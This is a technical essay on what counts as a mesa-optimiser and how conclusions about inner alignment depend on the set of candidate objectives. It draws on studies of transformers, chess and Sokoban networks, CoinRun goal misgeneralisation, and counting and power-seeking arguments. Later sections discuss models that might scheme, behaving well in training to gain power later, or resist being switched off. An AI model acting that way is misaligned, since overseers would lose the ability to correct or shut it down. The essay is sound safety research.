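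More tests make such explanations longer, as larger mazes do, because the rewritten objective needs another list of turns for each new version of the maze. The experimenter can also add a version of the maze for which the table has no entry. A system that guessed at each of the 20 junctions would have about one chance in a million of turning towards the nearest door every time.

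## Requiring that the objective be represented and searched over inside the model

An engineer who can look inside a model can tell a lookup table from a planner without testing it on new mazes, because the two compute their turns differently. Hubinger and colleagues rely on this difference when they require a mesa-optimiser to represent its objective explicitly and to search internally for options that score well on it. The requirement should exclude objectives that exist only in an observer's description, such as the bottle cap's. But the words "represent" and "search" can be applied to almost any neural network.

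### A classifier that searches its own labels

Suppose a network classifies photographs of animals. For one photograph it computes a score of 2.1 for "cat", 3.4 for "dog" and 0.7 for "fox", and it outputs the label with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues write that image classifiers are not, in general, optimisers. Yet the labels form a set of possible outputs, the network holds an explicit score for each of them, and its last step goes through the set to find the highest. If z_k(x) is the score of label k for image x, the output is

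$$f(x) = \arg\max_{k}\ z_k(x)$$

and nothing in the bare definition prevents us from calling z the mesa-objective.

This objective is degenerate. If the animal is a fox, the classifier is wrong by the base objective, but it has achieved its mesa-objective perfectly because "dog" is still the label with the highest score. The same is true for every image, however badly training went. A programmer can also put any fixed rule f in this form by using f's indicator objective as the scores and adding a step that looks for the highest. Networks that choose actions often end by scoring every action and taking the best. On the bare wording, all of these would be mesa-optimisers that never fail at their own objective.

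A network that estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate is a harder case. Its last step is the same as the classifier's, but its scores have a meaning apart from the choice they lead to. If the estimate is 7 and the agent goes on to collect 4, the estimate was wrong, even if the action was the best one available. This doesn't separate the network from the classifier, because a classifier's scores can usually be converted into probabilities, which can also be wrong. For example, a classifier might assign 90% probability to "dog" for a set of images when fewer than 90% of them show dogs. The definition needs some other addition to count the first network as an optimiser and exclude the classifier.

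### What one could add to the definition

One could require the system to consider more candidates than it has outputs. TreeQN, an agent that Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of an optimiser, explores a tree of imagined futures before it assigns a value to each action. With four actions and three steps of look-ahead, the tree contains 64 sequences, compared with only four possible outputs. The classifier fails this requirement because it considers only its labels. But a mouse that imagines moving left and moving right, and picks the move that leads to the cheese, also fails, even though it compares its moves by their results. The requirement also admits a program with an indicator objective, which searches all 2^20 lists of turns in the maze with 20 junctions for the one that matches a stored list.

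We could also require that the objective be separable from the search. The system's output would then be A(g, x), where g is the objective and A is a search procedure that would work equally well with a different g. The classifier passes this test, because "take the highest" works with any scores. But everything the network has learned about animals is in g, and A only compares the scores. Separability therefore needs a limit on how much of the computation the objective may do. In the maze, the door objective is much shorter than the list of turns that the search works out from it, whereas a stored list leaves the search nothing to work out. Kosoy's measure makes the same comparison of lengths, but it is easier here because the engineer only has to measure an objective she has found in the model, rather than consider every objective that a language can express.

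The most demanding addition is that an engineer can change the objective and predict how the behaviour will change. If she replaces "door" with "key" in the agent that looks for doors, she should be able to predict its 20 new turns using only the new objective and a map of the maze. A single edit should also redirect many different actions, in ways that depend on the surroundings. Without this condition, the classifier would seem to pass, because adding 10 to the score for "dog" makes it answer "dog" almost every time. That edit merely specifies the new output, just as changing the seventh entry in the stored list changes only the seventh turn.

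| System | More candidates than outputs | Search works with other objectives | One edit redirects many different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Mouse that compares two imagined moves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that matches a stored list of turns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner that looks for doors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last column excludes both degenerate cases while keeping the mouse, but it has weaknesses. A table with one list of turns for doors and another for keys would pass if the engineer tried only those two goals, and a network could have a goal and still fail because no simple edit changes that goal. The engineer must also edit the objective rather than the plan, since editing the plan changes the agent's route but not the place it is trying to reach.

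### A loss function inside a transformer

Some researchers have applied the definition quite literally to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and processes them in layers, where each token can collect information from others through attention. If the input contains a few examples of a task, a trained transformer can often do the next one correctly without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the network builds a loss function from the examples and descends its gradient while it processes the input. They concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimisers.

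Their construction uses linear regression. The input contains N examples (x_i, y_i) and a new question x_test, and the model to be learned has the form y = Wx. The loss is the average squared error on the examples, divided by two. One step of gradient descent with step size η, starting from W = 0, gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

An attention layer can compute this sum. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each example, multiplies each result by a "value" from the same example, and adds up the products. Here the query is x_test, the keys are the x_i, and the values are the y_i multiplied by η/N. The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, a step that turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.

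For instance, suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the task is to predict y at x = 3. With η = 0.2, the layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. This is the prediction for W = 1, halfway from the starting value of 0 to the correct value of 2. The layer also subtracts the prediction for W = 1 from each example's y value. A second layer can then work on the remaining errors, which takes W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

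### Almost any linear update descends the gradient of something

A finding that a network performs gradient descent sounds as if it shows that the network has an objective. For linear updates it shows very little. Let h be any list of numbers inside a network, and suppose a layer changes it to

$$h' = h + c - Mh$$

where c is a fixed vector and M is a symmetric matrix, meaning that its entry in row i and column j equals its entry in row j and column i. Now define the quadratic function

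$$Q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\top} M h - c^{\top} h$$

The gradient of the first term is ½(M + Mᵀ)h, which equals Mh because M is symmetric. The gradient of Q is therefore Mh − c, and h′ = h − ∇Q(h), so the layer has taken one step of gradient descent on Q with a step size of 1.

The argument holds whatever h stands for and wherever M came from. A layer that doubles a number takes a gradient step on −½h². A layer that swaps two numbers u and v takes a gradient step on ½(u − v)², even though the swap leaves that function's value unchanged. These quadratics are the counterpart of indicator objectives, because one can always construct them from the update.

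Symmetry excludes some updates, such as rotating a pair of numbers by 90 degrees, which is not a gradient step on any function. But this restriction disappears if the observer allows preconditioning, in which a matrix P multiplies the gradient before each step. With Q(h) = ½|h|² and P = M, every update of the form h′ = h − Mh is preconditioned gradient descent on Q, whether or not M is symmetric. A claim like *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent* therefore needs both a limit on P and a loss specified independently of the update.

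 The claim is the title of a later paper, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023).

The evidence therefore needs to pick out one loss. The prediction after a single step from W = 0 cannot do so, because different losses can have the same gradient at that point. One alternative to squared error is the linear loss −(1/N)Σ y_i W x_i, which is lower when predictions point in the same direction as the answers and keeps falling as those predictions grow. The table shows the value of W after each step in the example above.

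| Steps | W under squared error | W under the linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 |

### How well the experiments identify the loss

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, each with ten examples and ten input variables. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step on the squared error. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction so closely that averaging the two did not change performance. They also damped the steps of both methods and applied the trained layer several times in a row, and its error fell exactly as it does under gradient descent. This last test is the most useful for identifying the loss, because steps on the linear loss would not shrink as the predictions approached the answers.

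The trained layer also fails as the construction predicts. Training fixes a step size that suits inputs of a certain size. If the inputs in the example are three times as large, the same step size takes W from 0 to 9, although the correct value is still 2. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent both grew quickly on larger inputs. Because they knew the loss, they could attribute these errors to the step size, and so to poor optimisation rather than a different goal.

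Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps matched them well. For five layers, it needed ten tuned numbers: a step size and a correction for each layer. Ten numbers are far too few to reproduce an arbitrary set of updates on ten-dimensional inputs, so this description is not empty, unlike one that allows unlimited preconditioning. But a simple rescaling no longer made the five-layer network's weights match the construction, and the match was also looser with ordinary softmax attention.

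The following year, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved to networks that predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Their sequences came from simulated physical-style systems in which each state s_t determines the next. They wrote down the mesa-objective explicitly:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

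Here the network builds Φ, a model of the sequence, as it reads. The construction needs each token to contain the previous state as well as its own, but the input tokens don't include the previous state. In trained networks, a linear probe (a simple model that extracts information from a network's activations) recovered the previous state almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. This confirms a prediction of the theory, though a network could use the previous state for many other purposes.

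In these small networks, researchers found a particular objective as well as an optimisation-like process. This mesa-objective scores the fit to the examples already given, whereas the base objective scores the answer to the new question. Fitting noisy examples perfectly can therefore make that answer worse. Whether the network represents the loss "explicitly" is less clear. Its activations hold the remaining errors, but no part of the construction computes the loss itself. One gradient step from zero can also be described without any objective, as averaging the known answers weighted by how similar each example is to the question, and von Oswald and colleagues note the close link to such smoothing methods.

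They also caution that their results may explain only a limited part of in-context learning in larger models. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, object that regression of this kind is not agentic behaviour. That seems right, since the loss ranks predictors of a sequence and does not train the network to prefer one state of the world to another. A routine that minimises (x² − 2)² also fits the definition of an optimiser, but its goals are no cause for concern. Inner alignment is mostly about models that choose actions by their consequences, and the best evidence about such models comes from games.

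### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search procedure and asked whether the network alone had learned to look ahead. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, and examined whether the network, when choosing its first move, used information about the third move (its own next move after the opponent's reply).

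They ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from a square with no special role averaged only 0.55. One attention head often passed information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read off the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

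This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, but weaker evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of the look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

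Neither study found an objective. The programmers trained this part of the network to predict which moves the external search would favour, so the network might be looking ahead for winning moves or for the moves that a strong search would examine most. In these puzzles, the two kinds of move are nearly always the same, just as doors and red objects coincide in the maze, and a probe for the third move cannot show which kind the network is searching for.

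### A search that does not decide the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network often computes the correct move and then plays another. They applied the network's final move-selecting stage to the activations of earlier layers to see what it would have played if processing had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had identified also appeared in these puzzles, although some were weaker.

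The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers contain a general preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's play. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

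In these puzzles, whatever criterion guides the look-ahead does not decide the move, so it is not a mesa-objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. An engineer who correctly inferred the look-ahead's aim and predicted moves from it alone would be wrong every time. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move played. So the network explicitly represents an evaluation that favours the right move, but its choice of move does not follow it. The definition therefore also needs to require that the result of the search controls what the system does.

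The intervention is also the closest the chess work comes to altering an objective. It changed a preference and moved the network's play in the expected direction across thousands of positions. But the researchers took their measure of threats from an older chess program's hand-written evaluation, and they do not claim to know how the network implements the preference. They found an influence on its choices, which could be part of an objective or just a habit that usually works well. The training target counts against the reading that the network values safety and therefore made no mistake, because the search that generates the target would have given the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

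### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and acted on them.

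They trained probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before acting, the decoded plan predicted its later actions more accurately. In individual levels, the plan also seemed to change after it ran into an obstacle, but this evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes only from examples.

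To test whether the plans affected behaviour, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then altered the activations to discourage the short route and suggest the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with ones of similar strength based on random probes.

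| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results show that the plan guides the agent, but the edits changed the plan, not the objective. The agent took a detour and still put the boxes on the targets. Bush and colleagues therefore found planning but did not locate whatever makes one plan better than another.

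Taufeeque and colleagues went further with a network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels store planned paths. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

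They could also read much of the algorithm from the weights. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and at the targets, and its weights extend each segment square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along any path that hits a wall and erase it, leaving room for another route. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other. Strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40 by 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. The change extended the search without changing its objective, as one would hope if the search and the objective are separable.

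Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is an agentic mesa-optimiser, and that the numbers in its path channels act as a learned value function. The case for search is strong, but their own comparison with the reward shows that the case for an explicit objective is only partial. The base objective gives 10 for solving a level, 1 for each box placed on a target and −0.1 for every step. The path channels reflect the targets but not the step penalty, so a long path can have numbers as high as a short one. The network still tends to take short paths, because they grow from target to box sooner and then suppress competing paths. This preference comes from how the search runs and is not part of the represented value.

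Separating the objective from the search would therefore give the wrong account of this agent. An engineer who moved the same values into a search that considered all complete paths at once would get an agent whose choices did not depend on path length. The main interventions in both Sokoban studies also changed planned moves or the strength of the search. A more direct test of the objective would erase the network's internal representation of a target, create one on an empty square, and check whether the agent plans a new route and pushes a box there. But the network identifies targets by their red pixels, so the result would not show whether it was pursuing targets or red squares. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to change the game's colours, just as they would have to change the doors in the maze.

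### Goals without an explicit representation

Many people would say that a system can have a goal even if nothing inside it represents one. On Dennett's view, a tree is trying to catch sunlight, even though evolution found the good design and the tree performs no search. Similarly, an agent that has learned to estimate future reward accurately will pursue a high score in a game without considering any plans, and will keep doing so in new levels as long as its estimates stay accurate. Humans also seem to have goals, though nobody has found an explicit utility function in a brain.

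The second part of the objection is that an explicit objective may predict behaviour poorly in new situations, because a planner also depends on its model of the world. If that model is wrong outside the training data, the planner may pursue its objective so badly that the objective no longer predicts what it does. A description based on behaviour alone could then predict better.

The usual reply is that an observer who knows the internal mechanism can tell why a description works and when to expect it to fail. If a system evaluates outcomes and acts on that evaluation, its behaviour will depart from its objective where its model of the world is wrong or where the evaluation stops influencing the output. Sandmann and colleagues found such a failure and largely repaired it. Someone who had only watched the games would have seen a strong player that sometimes didn't play sacrifices it should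 have, and couldn't have told whether it had failed to find them or had found them and played something else.

The Sokoban agent gives some support to both sides. It does prefer short paths, and a strict requirement of explicit representation would exclude that preference. But an observer who inferred the preference from behaviour alone would wrongly expect it to hold everywhere. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. It therefore seems better to treat explicit representation as strong evidence for a particular objective than as a requirement for every objective. Anyone who drops the requirement still needs another way to exclude indicator objectives, because a system can also "have" those without representing them.

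## How conclusions about inner alignment change with the set of objectives assumed

An observer who accepts that a model can have goals it does not represent internally has to choose which objectives to consider. We can test how much conclusions about inner alignment depend on this choice by keeping the model fixed and changing only the list of candidate objectives. An agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun is a good test case because it stopped collecting coins once researchers moved them.

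### One agent under three sets of objectives

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

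Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to optimise something other than its training reward. In a capability failure, the agent instead dies or gets stuck. They do not claim that their network runs an internal search, so the example concerns its behavioural objective, not inner alignment in the strict sense.

| Objectives allowed | Which of them fit the behaviour | Verdict on the agent |
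|---|---|---|
| "Reach the coin" and "reach the far right" | Only "reach the far right" | It competently pursues the wrong goal |
| All rewards on states | Many, including a constant one | It is not pursuing the coin alone, but its goal is unsettled |
| All rewards on states and actions | The same ones and an indicator reward | It achieves its goal perfectly, even when it dies |

If the objective can be any reward on states, there are more candidates, such as touching the wall or going as far right as possible. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. However, the network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. In 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. An observer who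 infers the objective from the critic will therefore conclude that the agent wants to reach the wall, and will wrongly predict what it does there. "Go right" does not fit perfectly either, because the agent collected somewhat more coins than it would have if the coins had been invisible. A reward for going right with a small bonus for coins might fit better.

If rewards can also depend on actions, the indicator reward makes it impossible to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failures, as it did for the maze agent.

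Whether an agent counts as inner aligned also depends on how an observer extends the base objective to new situations. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The original reward function gives no reward for either object, so the agent has the wrong goal only if its designers meant "lines" and not "yellow things".

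More varied training removed most of the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent pursued coins anywhere in the level.

### A definition with a prior over rewards

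The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation makes the set of objectives explicit. Langosco and colleagues adapt Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. Let 𝓡 be the set of rewards that the observer allows, d a device (a fixed rule for acting), η the prior probability of each reward or device, and τ the path that the system takes. Then

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

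A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev.

The definition was checked on a 20 by 20 grid. Each allowed reward gave 1 for one square and 0 for all others. There was one reward for each accessible square, plus one that followed the true goal wherever it moved. The table shows the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so lower values are better.

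| What the policy does | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The definition correctly classifies the second policy as an agent with the wrong goal and the third as incompetent. But the classification of the second policy depends on the set 𝓡 of allowed objectives. If 𝓡 had contained only the true goal, that policy's path to the goal's old location would have looked like poor navigation.

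Now suppose that 𝓡 contains only indicator rewards, one for each device and with the same prior probability as that device. Suppose also that an agent follows its reward exactly as reliably as the corresponding device follows its rule. The two sums are then equal term by term, so p_agt never exceeds p_dev and no policy can misgeneralise its goal.

Adding indicator rewards to the sensible ones does less damage than putting them in their place. If a share w of the prior goes to the rewards for squares and the rest to indicator rewards, then

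$$p_{\text{agt}} = w\,p_{\text{squares}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{dev}}$$

This is greater than p_dev exactly when p_squares is, so the conclusion doesn't change. For the second policy, the path is about 8 million times more probable under the squares than under the devices. Even if w were one in a million, the odds would still favour a goal square over an indicator reward by about 8 to 1. An observer can tolerate degenerate objectives if the set also contains a good one with enough prior weight. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

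### A guarantee that does not mention the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the problem for a pair of rewards, the true goal R and a proxy goal R̃. One of their examples is a mouse that should find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is to go to that corner. A maze θ cannot reveal the difference if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

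$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Other mazes are "distinguishing". Suppose they make up 1% of the training mazes and total reward lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 unit of reward in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result.

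Their definitions handle degenerate proxies better when they are constant than when they are indicators. A constant proxy makes every policy optimal, so almost every maze is distinguishing, and ordinary training is enough to expose a mouse that ignores the cheese. But a mouse might solve the training mazes and walk into walls in all others. If R̃ is its indicator reward, the mouse pursues R̃ perfectly everywhere, so the definitions count its clumsiness as the pursuit of a wrong goal. They don't exclude this proxy, because they allow rewards to depend on actions.

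A second theorem avoids the difficulty because it does not depend on the proxy. The trainer lets an adversary choose the mazes where the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible total, is highest, instead of averaging over a fixed set of mazes. A policy within ε of the best result against this adversary has regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes it later meets. The bound covers losses from both wrong goals and clumsiness, without requiring anyone to tell them apart. The trainer must be able to generate the distinguishing mazes and have a reliable reward signal in them.

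In practice, the methods fall short of the theorem. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralised in two of three environments until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1% were. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. The most advanced one worked at every positive proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when it could calculate the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

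### Counting misaligned goals

Some arguments about inner alignment concern all possible goals, not the goal of a particular model. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes their general form. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether advanced models will scheme, that is, behave well in training to gain power later. He thinks much of the case for expecting scheming rests on some version of a counting argument. A wide variety of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, and a schemer would do nearly as well in training as a model with the intended goal.

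Counting goals requires a list of goals and a weight for each. In this example, the agent from earlier sections is trained at ten of the 20 junctions in its maze. The doors at those ten are red, and the agent turns towards the door every time. At the other ten, the door is blue and something red lies in the other direction. The table gives the probability that the agent will head for the door at all ten new junctions.

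| Objectives that fit the training | Weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door, red | Equal | 1 in 2 |
| Door, and ten slightly different versions of red | Equal | 1 in 11 |
| All 1,024 lists of turns that begin with the ten learned turns | Equal | 1 in 1,024 |
| Door (7 bits), red (5 bits) | Halved for each extra bit | 1 in 5 |
| Door, red and all 1,024 lists (20 bits each) | Halved for each extra bit | Just under 1 in 5 |

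The agent and its training are the same in every row. The second row differs from the first only because the observer divided one goal into ten. The third row uses indicator objectives, so counting them amounts to counting possible behaviours. With a penalty for length, those 1,024 objectives barely affect the result.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise such arguments with an analogy. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than fit it, so a counting argument implies that networks will overfit massively, but they usually do not. Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no good reason to treat all goals as equally likely, and also doubt that an AI has fundamental goals separate from its behaviour.

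One commenter replied to their post that networks rarely overfit today because researchers worked hard to find techniques that prevent it, and that nobody yet has such techniques for scheming. Another commenter agreed that a uniform prior over goals is a very bad model, but distinguished the strict argument, which needs such a prior, from a hazier one, which is that scheming should be taken seriously because many different goals lead to it. The commenter thought the hazier argument was stronger but still weak evidence. Carlsmith welcomed the challenge and wrote that theoretical arguments about scheming had received too little scrutiny.

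The analogy with overfitting refutes the counting argument in the third row of the table, since a network that picked among lists of turns at random would generalise no better than chance, and trained networks do better. The analogy is weaker against the first and fourth rows, where the rival is a short goal that training might produce. CoinRun supports both points. When 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, countless indicator objectives still fitted the training data, yet the agent mostly went for coins in new levels. When no levels had randomly placed coins, the agent learned to go right. The likelihood of a goal therefore depends on which of the fitting goals training favours, and this can't be determined by counting them.

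### Power and the domain of the utility function

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) uses a more careful count. It shows that in many environments, most reward functions on states make it optimal to keep options open. The proofs group each reward function with those obtained by rearranging its values among the states, so they do not need a uniform prior.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can enter a cell, where its three buttons do nothing, or a hall, where each button opens the door to a different room. It presses one button after entering, so it can end up in four places. If each place has a different reward, the four values can be assigned to the places in 24 ways. The cell has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 18. So whatever the four values are, the hall is the better choice in three quarters of the arrangements.

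Turner has pointed out that the result changes if utility depends on the whole history of actions and observations. In the cell, the agent can also press any of the three buttons. It sees the same blank wall whichever it presses, but the three histories contain different actions and so can have different utilities.

| What utility depends on | Distinct results from the cell | Distinct results from the hall | Share of arrangements favouring the hall |
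|---|---|---|---|
| The final place | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The history of observations | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The history of actions and observations | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The tendency to keep options open disappears in the last row. The larger set includes an indicator utility for every deterministic policy, and these utilities favour entering the cell as often as entering the hall. The same happens in any deterministic environment where the agent always has the same number of actions, because each first action leads to equally many histories.

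Anyone who argues that most possible mesa-objectives would lead a model to resist being switched off therefore has to specify what those objectives are defined over, such as states or histories. Restricting them to states supports the argument. A preference for simplicity may also support it, because a utility function that ranks four places has a shorter description than one that ranks every history. Neither assumption follows from the mathematics. The theorems also don't predict what training will produce, because a training process may favour some arrangements of the rewards over others.

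### How far apart two objectives are

If inner alignment is agreement between objectives, it seems natural to measure the distance between them. A useful measure has to ignore harmless changes of scale and added potentials. MacDermott and colleagues point out that in the simplest case, where utility depends only on whether a mouse gets the cheese, there are only three possibilities: the utility of getting the cheese is higher than, lower than or equal to the utility of not getting it. All other differences are matters of scale.

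In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between reward functions. It puts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, then calculates the correlation between the two results, which ignores scale and added constants. A constant reward has no variation, so its correlation with any reward is zero divided by zero, and its EPIC distance is undefined.

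STARC, a family of distances that Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles this case separately. One version works as follows. Let V be the value function of some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The standard form of a reward is

$$C(R)(s,a) = R(s,a) - V(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The next step divides C(R) by its length, or leaves it at zero if its length is zero. The distance between two rewards is the distance between their normalised versions.

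The table applies this to the two-state world, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The four numbers are for staying in A, switching in A, staying in B and switching in B.

| Reward | Original values | Standard form | Distance from "go to A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator for "go to A" | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| The same with a potential | 2, 10, 0, −8 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
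| Indicator for "always stay" | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.41 |
| Indicator for "go to B" | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2 |

The first two rewards look very different, but the distance between them is correctly zero. The constant reward is at distance 1 from every reward that favours some policies over others. This puts it closer to "go to A" than "always stay" is, although an agent with a constant reward may go to B and remain there. An engineer who accepted any model whose objective was within 1.2 of the base objective would accept that agent. The verdict, like the formula, therefore needs a separate rule for the constant reward.

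Measuring the distance between two rewards also requires choosing the situations in which to compare them. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so a reward for being at the coin and a reward for being at that end have the same value in every state, and the distance between them is zero. The distance becomes positive once the comparison includes levels with the coin elsewhere.

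### Definitions that include more than the danger

A set of objectives that identifies a model's goal well may still be the wrong one for proving that the model is safe. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski describes the core problem as the lack of a strong argument that training will not produce a misaligned mesa-optimiser. A rich space of models contains some misaligned mesa-optimisers, and some of these will be among the few very high-scoring models that training selects. Ruling them out requires a definition, and Demski considers "internal search" too vague. He proposes an operational definition that is "tight", meaning that it includes more than necessary, so that ruling out everything it covers also rules out the danger.

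Let D be the set of models that would do harm and O the set of models that the definition covers. The definition is tight if D lies entirely inside O. A proof that training never produces a member of O then also rules out every model in D. An exclusion condition makes O smaller. If it removes only harmless cases such as bottle caps, the proof still rules out every model in D, but if it removes even one harmful model, the proof no longer does.

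Proving that a network contains no search for outputs that score well on a represented objective might not rule out failures like the CoinRun agent's. Nobody has shown that this agent searches, so it might meet that description and still run past the coins. Requiring 14 bits of credit would also be too strict, because it would exclude any agent that makes a single choice between two options, however important the choice.

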